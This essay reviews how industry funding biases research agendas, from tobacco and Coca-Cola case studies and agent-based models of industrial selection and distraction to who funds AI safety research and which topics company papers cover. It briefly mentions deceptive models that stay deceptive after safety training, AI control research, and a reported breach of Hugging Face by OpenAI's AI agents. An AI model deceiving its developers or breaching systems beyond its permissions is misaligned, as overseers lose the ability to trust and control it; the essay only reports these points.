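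By the 1990s the industry faced the prospect of a ban on smoking at work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) uses internal documents and court records to describe a research plan that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, considered in August 1991. The plan's stated purpose was to encourage regulators to adopt a ventilation standard and to discourage them from banning smoking. One of its four proposed projects would "develop data demonstrating" that exposure to other people's smoke in a typical workplace was too low to pose a significant risk, so the planners had specified the finding they wanted before anyone took a measurement.

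It was reasonable to ask how much smoke people breathed at work. Estimates of non-smokers' lung cancer risk came from studies of people married to smokers, and in 1988 a consultant had told the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, that workplace exposure needed to be measured. OSHA did not follow this up. When it proposed strict limits on workplace smoking in 1994, it had to assume that exposure at work was at least as high as at home. The tobacco industry paid for the study that tested this assumption.

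The 16 Cities Study covered 1,564 non-smokers. Each wore one air-sampling pump at work and another for the rest of the day, and kept a diary of how many cigarettes people smoked nearby. Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, presented the results to OSHA and, with colleagues, published them in 1996. They concluded that exposure was two to four times higher in smokers' homes than in workplaces that allowed smoking. But scientists at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had designed the study, collected the air samples and analysed them. Jenkins and his colleagues thanked these scientists in the paper but did not list them as authors.

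The researchers counted workplaces as "smoking workplaces" even if they confined smoking to designated areas or the participant saw nobody smoke. More than half of the smoking workplaces restricted smoking in some way. The median nicotine concentration was 0.575 micrograms per cubic metre in workplaces without restrictions, about 6.5 times the 0.088 in those with them. Combining the two groups roughly halved the average that the researchers reported for smoking workplaces. The industry then used this low average, which partly reflected the benefit of restrictions, to argue that restrictions were unnecessary.

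The researchers also compared people exposed at home with people exposed at work, which did not suit the decision OSHA faced. A regulator considering a ban needs to know how much a smoky workplace adds to a person's total exposure. Barnes and colleagues therefore regrouped the same data by whether participants lived with smokers. Working in a smoking workplace doubled 24-hour exposure for those who did and raised it more than tenfold for those who did not. Smoke-free workplaces would therefore have halved exposure for people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminated it for the others.

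The data even gave some support to OSHA's assumption. People exposed only at work breathed in about half as much smoke over the day as people exposed only at home, but they spent half as many hours at work as the others did at home (8 against 16), so their hourly exposure was similar.

Jenkins showed some independence from the industry. In 1993 he complained to the funder that too few participants both lived and worked with smokers, and the funder paid for four more cities. But he left the diary counts of cigarettes out of the results submitted to OSHA, and told its hearing in 1995 that such self-reports were of doubtful value. In 1999 he co-wrote a paper that used those counts and found that the number of cigarettes did affect exposure. Later papers from the same data, published long after the OSHA hearings ended, showed that making workplaces smoke-free removes most of a non-smoker's exposure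 there.

In 1997 a judge refused to let Jenkins testify about the study in a lawsuit by flight attendants, because Reynolds's involvement raised doubts about the study's reliability. OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001. Barnes and colleagues have strong evidence that the industry commissioned the study to stop the rule, but they don't show that the study caused the withdrawal.

Philip Morris promoted ventilation more directly. *The so-called "Spanish model"* (Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández, 2011) describes how the company funded a scheme for hotels, restaurants and bars to offer ventilation or separate smoking rooms as an alternative to bans. The scheme grew from 460 sites in 9 countries in 1995 to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999, when it cost $15 million. A Spanish law of 2006 allowed smoking in small bars and restaurants if the owner chose, much as the company had proposed, and other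 countries adopted similar exemptions. But Austria, Croatia, Germany and Switzerland did so without having hosted the scheme, so the scheme cannot fully explain the exemptions. Spain ended its exemptions in 2011.

*"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* (Muggli, Lee and colleagues, 2008) reports that British American Tobacco installed air filters that it knew did not remove the harmful parts of smoke. The company described such arrangements as a "route to avoid smoking bans". It also funded the Beijing Liver Foundation, partly to divert public attention from smoking to liver disease. Hepatitis was a serious problem in China, and much of the foundation's work seems to have been genuine health education. Funders can use accurate information to distract people, a tactic known as industrial distraction.

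### Exercise research and sugary drinks

Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who presented obesity as an imbalance between calories consumed and calories burned. On this view, people can offset a high intake with plenty of exercise. Greenhalgh (2024) writes in *Big Food’s Corporate Science Takes Firm Hold in China* that few experts accept exercise as the priority solution to obesity.

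*Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analyses Coca-Cola's proposal for the network, which an executive at the company emailed to a few academics in July 2014. According to the proposal, the company had failed to develop an alternative to the strategies that others were putting forward. The network would "play offence with alternative solutions" and counter "extreme" ones, which Barlow and colleagues take to mean taxes and bans on unhealthy food. It would also look independent. In an earlier email, the same executive had told two of the academics that Coca-Cola needed to be "hands-off" as the network got started.

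The network was a small part of Coca-Cola's spending. The company disclosed $21.8 million in support for scientific research in the United States from 2010 onwards, according to the Oxford Martin School. In *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) used software to sort the topics of 389 articles that acknowledged the company's funding, and found an emphasis on physical activity and energy balance.

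They also checked the company's published lists of researchers it supported, which named 218 people. Articles from the same period that acknowledged Coca-Cola's funding had 907 authors, and only 42 names appeared in both. This exaggerates the gap, because one author may hold the grant for a whole team. But when Serôdio and colleagues set aside every article with a listed author, 152 articles remained that a count based on the company's lists would have missed.

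One funded project that Nestle (2019) singles out found that less active children aged 9 to 11 in 12 countries were more likely to be obese. According to the funding statement, Coca-Cola required only that the study be global and had no role in its design, analysis or write-up. Readers can accept both the statement and the result. A company that pays for enough studies of exercise will produce a large literature on exercise without interfering in any of them.

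Alice Fabbri, Taylor Holland and Lisa Bero tried to measure this kind of agenda bias. As *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* explains, they searched the websites of ten large food companies and found usable lists of projects from only two sources, Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre for cocoa. The figures given earlier, about 40 per cent for exercise and 10 per cent for highly processed food, come from the 204 publications that these 37 projects produced. About a tenth of the publications concerned research methods or research integrity, which may also interest a company that wants to question unwelcome studies.

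These figures are better evidence about Coca-Cola than about the food industry. Of the 24 Mars publications, 23 dealt with nutrients and only one with physical activity. The count also includes no independent research for comparison. Exercise is a normal subject for obesity research, so 40 per cent would mean little if independent researchers devoted a similar share of their work to it.

In an earlier paper, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017) compared the topics of 121 long-term studies of diet and obesity and found no significant difference between industry-funded and other research. But only 8.3 per cent of the studies, about ten, disclosed food industry funding, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. Some of the others may also have had undisclosed industry funding. The result is therefore only a weak reason for caution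 about Coca-Cola's figures.

Indirect support can matter too. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of Spanish health organisations that received Coca-Cola funding between 2010 and 2016. Of the articles these organisations published, 70 per cent focused on inactivity rather than sugar as a cause of obesity.

The wider evidence points to a more ordinary commercial motive. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of corporate influence on research agendas in various fields. In 19 of them, according to the University of Sydney (2018), industry tended to favour questions about products, processes or activities that it could market. Of the other 17, seven used internal documents and ten asked researchers about their experience. A company that funds research it can turn into products will neglect restrictions, which it cannot sell, even if nobody there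 intends to distract anyone. An AI company with the same motive would study filters before reasons for delay.

One response is to look for missing questions. Petticrew, Glover and colleagues (2023), in *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, advise reviewers of research to consider how studies frame a problem and what they leave out. They give the example of a review of drinking among sexual and gender minorities, paid for by a charity that the alcohol industry funds. The reviewers asked how common drinking was, how it changed over people's lives and which interventions helped. They did not ask what drove it, although other researchers had written about alcohol companies' marketing to these groups.

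### Intent and effect

Internal documents are good evidence of intent. The sugar foundation in 1950, the Tobacco Institute in 1991 and Coca-Cola in 2014 all wrote that they wanted to find alternatives to restriction. Published papers could not establish this intent, since an honest researcher with no industry funding might choose the same topics.

The usual denials may be true of individual studies without conflicting with this evidence, because agenda bias does not depend on changing any result. After *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) analysed emails, a Coca-Cola spokesperson told the BMJ (2020) that the company "does not influence the outcomes of any scientific study" and that the emails predated its 2015 promise to disclose research funding. Times Higher Education's *Corporate sponsorship ‘risks turning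 food research into a marketing exercise’* reports that universities and academics also denied that corporate money had influenced their work.

The documents that reach the public come from lawsuits, freedom of information requests and, in the sugar case, one chemist's files, so they are not a random sample. BeverageDaily's *Flawed findings* (2017) criticised a different study of Coca-Cola for drawing conclusions about the food industry from a single email between two former employees. That objection is fair against a claim about a whole industry, but weaker against Barnes and colleagues, who reviewed about 500 documents on one study.

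People also write internal documents to impress their colleagues. In February 1970 the sugar foundation told its scientific advisers that the link between sugar and tooth decay might soon become "a purely academic issue", and described how closely its president had worked with the head of the government's task force. The foundation depended on the industry's money, so it had good reason to exaggerate its influence. Coca-Cola's proposal similarly records what the company hoped the network would do, which may be more than the network did.

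To prove that industry money had an effect, historians would need to know what researchers would have studied without it. A dispute over sugar and heart disease shows how hard that is. In 2016 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that the Sugar Research Foundation had paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s for a literature review that played down the risks of sugar and emphasised those of fat. Two years later the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied that this was normal scientific practice. The doctors had already published influential research blaming fat, and John Yudkin, the leading scientist who blamed sugar, had taken money from the dairy and egg industries.

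An essay in Zócalo Public Square argues that even if the Harvard doctors were sincere, the funding mattered because it let researchers who already held a view convenient to the funder do more work and reach more people. This argument does not settle how much difference one paid review made in a field where many scientists already suspected fat.

It is also unclear how much the sugar industry changed the National Caries Program. The dental institute would almost certainly have funded fluoride without the industry's help, and might have tried the enzyme too. It is much less certain whether it would have funded a test that ranked foods. A comparison with dental research in a country where the sugar industry had no such access might help answer that, but Kearns and colleagues did not make one.

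## How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

The dispute over sugar and heart disease was partly about whether the Harvard doctors believed what they wrote. But a company can shift what a whole field studies or believes without changing any researcher's mind. Philosophers of science have modelled two ways to do this. In industrial selection, the company chooses which researchers to support, and in industrial distraction, it chooses which topics to promote.

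### The heart rhythm drugs

The standard example of industrial selection comes from cardiology. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe how doctors came to believe that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed the idea in 1979, but warned that the drugs could make some patients worse and that most needed no treatment. Lown's group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs by whether heartbeats became regular. That takes days or weeks to measure, while measuring survival takes years and costs far more.

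Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They held a conference on how the US drug regulator, the FDA, should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Regular heartbeats gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers with no industry funding. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views as he had before the companies began supporting him. Researchers who shared his views published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels.

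A large randomised trial then tested the drugs, including flecainide and encainide, against a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on either of those two died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to the final figures in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Doctors had prescribed such drugs widely, and one estimate puts the deaths they caused in the tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which suggests that the money had not corrupted them.

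Selection was probably not the only cause. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial in which nine of 49 patients given a similar drug, lorcainide, died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators put this down to chance and did not publish the results until 1993. Holman and Bruner say the companies simply stopped funding their critics, but Holman wrote in 2021 that the industry blacklisted researchers who raised concerns. The history alone therefore can't show that selection is enough to mislead a field.

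### How industrial selection works

To test this, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot affect what anyone believes. It is a "bandit" model, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* explains, a gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to find out by playing them. The simulated researchers likewise learn about treatments by trying them.

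Twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which works 50 per cent of the time, and treatment B, which works 45 per cent of the time. In the heart example, B is the company's drug and A is leaving the patient untreated. Each researcher can run 50 to 100 trials a round and uses them all on the treatment they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.

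The researchers use different methods. One might count a regular heartbeat as a success while another counts only survival, so the same drug looks better to the first than to the second. The model represents this by drawing each researcher's success rates at random from a bell curve around the true values. Each round also has a 2 per cent chance that a researcher leaves the field. The newcomer who replaces them copies the methods of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy a productive one.

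The company funds any researcher whose methods overstate B's success rate by more than a set margin. If the margin is 3 percentage points, it funds researchers whose trials of B succeed more than 48 per cent of the time. The money only lets them run more trials. Suppose all 20 researchers ran 75 trials a round and five received funding for 100 more each. Those five would run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials (44 per cent), and newcomers would copy them about 44 per cent of the time.

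Even small amounts of funding made the field less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. The effect depended on researchers using different methods, because otherwise the company had no basis for choosing among them. But varied methods made the field less reliable even without a company, because some of them favoured the worse treatment.

In Holman and Bruner's model, independent funding could make the bias worse. They added a public funder that supported any researcher who ran at least 75 trials a round. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone would qualify if the company paid for 20 more, but an equally productive researcher without company money would not. Public money therefore went disproportionately to researchers whose methods favoured the drug. The field did much better when the public funder ignored trials that the company had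 paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, argue that a real funder might struggle to apply that rule because researchers often fail to disclose industry money. They also criticise the model for assuming that the company knows in advance how each researcher's trials will turn out. In their simulation, the company had to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produced results it liked. It could still stop the field from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead most scientists to the false conclusion. To do this, it had to make half its funding choices at random. If it committed too early to scientists who looked promising, it failed to exploit the field.

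Adding another funder that chose scientists at random weakened the bias. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore suggest exploring lotteries for research grants, which usually draw from proposals that have passed a quality check. But they didn't simulate a funder that rewards past success, so their results don't directly show that a lottery would do better than such a funder.

### An invented example from AI safety

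The same process can change which topics a field studies. In this invented example, 50 AI safety researchers study mitigations and 50 study restrictions, and all are equally able and honest. Companies fund only the mitigation researchers, who can then each write three papers in the time the others take to write one. When all 100 retire, universities fill the posts in proportion to each topic's share of papers, and the same funding continues.

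| Generation | Researchers on mitigations | Researchers on restrictions | Papers on mitigations | Papers on restrictions | Mitigations' share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Second | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Third | 90 | 10 | 270 | 10 | 96% |

Funding produces the initial 75 per cent share for mitigation papers, and hiring on the basis of output produces the later rise, without anyone altering a result. If universities split the posts evenly between the topics, the share would stay at 75 per cent. If the second hundred researchers joined the first hundred instead of replacing them, the share would reach 83 per cent. If funding let mitigation researchers write only a fifth more papers than the others, their share would be 55 per cent in the first generation and 59 per cent in the second.

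The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model are all trying to answer the same question, and the field can end up with the wrong answer. The invented example shows agenda bias instead, because the two groups study different questions. A policymaker might mistake the 90 per cent for a measure of expert opinion and conclude that few experts ever thought restrictions worth studying.

### How industrial distraction works

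Accurate research can also weaken a justified belief that a product is harmful. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, explain how, using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Their main example is Coca-Cola's promotion of research on exercise. One version of the model has three variables, each a statement that may be true or false:

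- I (the industry's product): a high intake of sugary drinks leads to obesity.
- D (the distraction): high rates of inactivity lead to obesity.
- U (the undesirable outcome): obesity is increasing.

The learner starts out 60 per cent confident in I and 40 per cent confident in D, and treats the two as independent. Obesity has a 10 per cent chance of increasing if neither is true, 80 per cent if only one is true and 90 per cent if both are. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary worlds.

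| What leads to obesity | Worlds | Worlds where obesity is increasing |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 240 | 216 |
| Sugary drinks only | 360 | 288 |
| Inactivity only | 160 | 128 |
| Neither | 240 | 24 |

The learner first finds out that obesity is increasing, which leaves 656 possible worlds. Sugary drinks are a cause in 504 of them, so the learner's confidence that they are a cause rises from 60 to 77 per cent. The learner then finds out from good research that inactivity leads to obesity, which leaves 344 worlds. Sugary drinks are a cause in 216 of those, so confidence falls to 63 per cent. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because once inactivity accounts for some of the increase, the learner has less reason to blame sugary drinks.

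The learner has made no mistake, and is still slightly more confident than at the start that sugary drinks are to blame. O'Connor and Freeborn object that companies choose which causes to publicise, so the research people hear about is not a fair sample of what scientists could find out. People hear a lot about inactivity and too little about sugary drinks, and even a rational learner can end up with a false picture.

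Explaining away also depends on how the causes combine. Here, either sugary drinks or inactivity alone is enough to make an increase in obesity likely. If sugary drinks harmed only inactive people, evidence of inactivity would make it more likely that the drinks were a cause. Similarly, if an AI-assisted attack requires both a malicious user and a capable model, research on malicious users does not make the model any less of a cause.

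O'Connor and Freeborn also model belief in remedies, which is closer to the question about AI. Their learner starts out 60 per cent confident that sugar causes tooth decay and 10 per cent confident that an effective vaccine exists. News that decay is increasing raises the learner's confidence that sugar is a cause to 93 per cent, but coming to believe that the vaccine exists lowers it to 75 per cent. A learner who believes in a remedy may also expect less harm in future. That matters more for AI, because many of the feared harms have not happened.

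O'Connor and Freeborn argue that distracting people with remedies usually requires false or exaggerated claims, because a remedy that prevented the harm would need no propaganda. This seems right for the tooth decay vaccine. But the National Caries Program neglected its food test while funding fluoride and sealants, which worked. Research on effective remedies may therefore also displace research on other questions.

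Companies can also draw attention to a policy's downsides. In another of O'Connor and Freeborn's examples, wind power has an 80 per cent chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 50 per cent chance of harm to birds worth −1, for an expected value of 0.3. If new evidence raises the chance of harm to 90 per cent, the expected value falls to −0.1, although the benefit is unchanged. Research on how delaying an AI release would affect legitimate users could reduce support for the delay in the same way.

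Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media companies already use distraction. They cite a Facebook study that attributed polarisation more to users than to the platform's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or facilitated research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing undesirable content. Independent researchers have had few tools for examining the algorithms, so they too have concentrated on users. These examples fit the theory, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not measure how common such research is or compare it with what researchers would otherwise have studied.

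### What the models can establish

Rubin and Šešelja discuss in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* how far to rely on such simplified models. Rubin treats Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the belief that industry funding biases science only by corrupting researchers. If that belief is false, conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training are not enough to prevent bias.

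Šešelja is more cautious, because showing that something could cause an outcome does not show that it did. A well-known model by the economist Thomas Schelling shows that people's preferences about their neighbours can produce segregated cities, but institutional racism may be a bigger cause of segregation in a real city. To apply a model to a real case, researchers would need to fit it to data, such as publication records, and check its predictions. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, also found industry influence to be a plausible threat using a less simplified simulation, but the scientists in it were still simulated.

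None of these models uses data on AI research. They show that AI safety could become biased towards mitigations without misconduct, but not that it has. Industrial selection would require that companies favoured researchers with certain approaches, and that their extra output helped those researchers gain posts or influence. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) investigates the first condition in another field by examining how selectively companies support particular researchers.

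### Why some scholars are less worried

Scholars of research policy, who mostly work in economics departments and business schools, generally think that partnerships between universities and industry are good for research, while philosophers of science mostly think they are harmful. Holman (2021), in *What, Me Worry?*, found that the two groups hardly read each other's work. A review of each literature cited more than 100 sources, and the two reviews had none in common.

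Holman argues that research policy scholars are positive about academics working with industry partly because of what they measure. They typically count researchers' papers and patents and look at the rank of the journals that publish them. Academics who work with industry tend to do well by these measures, at least until such work makes up more than 30 to 40 per cent of their projects. But a biased paper in a leading journal still counts as a success. Judging whether each paper is sound would take expert knowledge of every field, and these studies can cover thousands of researchers. Judging whether a field has chosen the right questions is even harder, since there may be no single correct research agenda.

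Many philosophers who study industry funding came to it through tobacco, drug safety or environmental regulation, where an accurate finding can cost a company money. Others came from feminist philosophy, which tends to criticise existing power structures, or were worried about the commercialisation of universities. They have therefore paid little attention to research in which companies profit from getting the right answer, such as oil exploration or the development of Covid-19 vaccines. AI safety includes both kinds of research. A company that sells a chatbot needs to know whether its filter works, but may lose money if research shows that the chatbot should not be on sale.

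Holman cites a research policy study that bears directly on industrial selection. The study found that moderate engagement with industry improved academics' reputations and their chances of winning public grants, which is close to what Holman and Bruner's model assumes. But it also found that academics with very close ties to industry lost standing among their peers. The model leaves out this effect, which could limit the bias.

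Holman proposes testing the research policy scholars' measures of productivity on the heart rhythm drug studies, because the truth about those drugs is now known. If the misleading studies mostly appeared in minor journals, the measures would have identified the better science. But if industry funding led to more papers in better journals, research that contributed to thousands of deaths would have scored well. One case would not settle the dispute, but a series of cases with the second result would undermine the claim that productivity is a good guide to scientific knowledge.

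## Who pays for AI safety research and what it studies

How much industrial selection or distraction could bias AI safety research depends partly on how much of it companies fund. Companies employ many safety researchers, but there is no known published figure for what they spent on them in 2026. This is a large gap because company researchers also get computing power and access to unreleased models that few grants could buy. Most available figures cover grants to people outside the companies, and philanthropists give far more of that money than companies do.

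### Philanthropists, companies and governments

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders, including Manifund, will give in 2026. The estimates add up to about $1.85 billion. Many are best guesses, and the total counts some money twice where one funder gives through another. These are the six largest estimates.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Ties to AI companies |
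|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Its main donors moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees |
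| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Depends on its donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz |

The OpenAI Foundation's grants count as industry funding, because the foundation would have less to give if a research finding lowered OpenAI's value. They make up about 13 per cent of the total. If Coefficient Giving's budget still draws on Anthropic shares, its grants count too, and industry funding rises to about two-thirds of the total. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that by default it would keep no stake in the AI companies it invests in. It donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy grants don't depend on how those companies perform. This policy covers new investments, but it leaves open where the rest of Coefficient Giving's budget comes from.

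Funding for AI safety could soon be much larger. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. If a tenth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would be about twice what Manifund expects from all 13 funders this year.

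Funders with some connection to the industry can still pay for scrutiny of it. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports. Redwood investigated a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so the example does not show how donors with Anthropic shares would treat unwelcome findings about Anthropic.

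Funders also differ in what they say they want. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, which are or could become deployment restrictions. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biological and cyber defences, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Much of this would be mitigation. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in such grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list, so outsiders could not check what it chose to fund.

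Philanthropic money often pays for the same technical subjects that companies study. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a nonprofit that does technical safety research. The nonprofit's main supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. A donor who favours restrictions may also want better safeguards.

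Companies' own grants to outside researchers are smaller and often come as computing power. According to Manifund, Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, set aside $5 million for safety research. Google DeepMind joined a group of funders offering up to $10 million for research on how AI systems interact. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft back the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million linked to the UK AI Security Institute, but no published figure separates their money from the other contributors'. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023. It announced no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down.

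Some of these offers show what a company would like people to study. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service. The company had recently released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It suggests research on making such models safer to release, on how attempts to align models fail, and on measuring and forecasting risk, and it also invites proposals on other subjects. Research on safer release will mostly produce mitigations, such as training that improves a model's skill at defending computer systems more than at attacking them. A risk forecast, however, could give a reason not to release a model's weights.

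OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to an international research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms help protect the findings from the funder's influence, but they do less to protect the choice of research questions, where agenda bias arises.

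Governments have also become large funders. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses a hand-built dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including about $764 million in individual grants. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of this, the British research agency ARIA for $74 million and Canada for $36.5 million. The article's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. The dataset contains only about $335 million in grants from all sources from 2024 to mid-2026, while Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone.

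The same dataset links industry mainly with technical safety, and government bodies and policy institutes mainly with governance. A critic of company funding would expect this pattern, but research groups outside industry also lean towards technical safety, and the dataset includes only the events its compiler found. Grants do not seem to determine what people study. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, received only about $1 million in recorded grants but far more attention from researchers than that sum would predict. Companies may have paid for much of this work through salaries, which the grant figures leave out.

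### Company money in universities

Concern about who pays for academic AI research predates ChatGPT. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

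Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from at least one of the companies at some point. Of the 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58 per cent) had received such money. When they also counted graduate funding and past employment, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie.

Among all professors who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money. That is also 58 per cent, so the figure for ethics researchers is no evidence that the companies singled them out. Another 16 ethics researchers published too little about their funding to be classified, so the true share of ethics researchers with company money at these universities could be from 39 to 71 per cent.

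Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors studied, and they say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academia. They argue that professors who need grants will adjust their proposals to suit likely funders, even if the companies have no plan to influence them. They also note that researchers need access to a company's systems to do much critical work on them. A professor who wants to expose a problem may therefore have to accept the same kind of tie to the company as one who wants to help it.

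### What three companies published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on the safe development of AI that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The researchers read each title and abstract and put the paper in the single category that fitted best.

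The largest category, with 31 papers (39 per cent), was human feedback, which covers methods of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Interpretability had 19 papers (24 per cent), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs had 10 (13 per cent) and safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or tendencies, had 9 (11 per cent). Only one paper concerned "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. None was mainly about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers.

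These categories give a rough idea of how many papers offer mitigations and how many imply restrictions. Human feedback, robustness and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) mostly produce mitigations and account for 43 of the 80 papers. Evaluations, model organisms and research on whether AI systems seek power are more likely to produce findings that imply restrictions, and account for 13. But a robustness paper can show that every known defence fails, and an evaluation can show that a model is harmless. The study also excluded research on policy and on systems already in use, so its sample could not include papers proposing limits on released products.

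Some safety research stays unpublished, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stand to gain or lose from each topic. They considered how research on the topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table summarises their reasoning for four topics.

| Topic | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that break the law | Much more helpful chatbots |
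| Interpretability | Attracts researchers, though few customers notice | Helps a company meet rules on explaining decisions, but could hasten such rules | Insights that may help improve models |
| Safety evaluations | Support claims that a model is safe, but a failed test is embarrassing | Satisfy testing rules, and let the company shape the tests | Lessons in making models more capable |
| Model organisms | May alarm the public | May lead to new rules and greater legal liability | Little direct benefit |

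Research on human feedback benefits a company on all three counts, and it is also the topic with the most papers. Training on people's judgements began as a safety technique, but it made chatbots much better at doing what users ask. Research on model organisms is close to the opposite. If researchers show that a deceptive model stays deceptive after safety training, they strengthen the case for regulation and may expose the company to lawsuits, because a company that knew of a danger is easier to find negligent.

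A company needs evaluations so it can say its model passed them, but it also has reason to make them easy. Delaney and colleagues point out that paying outside testers only partly solves this problem, because a tester who wants more work might also design lenient tests. They recommend that governments and philanthropists support research on evaluations regardless of how much companies do themselves.

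As in food research, a preference for mitigations could arise without anyone wanting to suppress bad news. But this argument is about motives, and nobody asked the companies why they chose their topics. Delaney and colleagues also set aside the values of the companies' staff, although the founders of all three gave reducing large-scale risks from AI as an important motive. Their forecast that companies would have little incentive to study the safety of multiple interacting AI systems now looks less secure, because this is the subject of the call for research that Google DeepMind helped to fund in 2026. They had noticed DeepMind's interest at the time, and observed that companies selling AI agents would benefit if those agents cooperated well.

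### Company papers and university papers

The 80 papers have no comparison group, and academics might have divided their attention in much the same way. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, although they sorted papers differently. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

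The researchers split credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 generative AI papers and the universities 3,578. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

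| | High-risk subjects | Other generative AI papers | Total | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 67 | 1,460 | 1,527 | 4.4% |
| Universities | 217 | 3,361 | 3,578 | 6.1% |

The odds that a paper covers these subjects are 67/1,460 (0.046) for companies and 217/3,361 (0.065) for universities, an odds ratio of about 0.71. If we treat the weighted counts as whole papers, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.94. Companies therefore studied these subjects somewhat less than universities did, but neither group studied them much.

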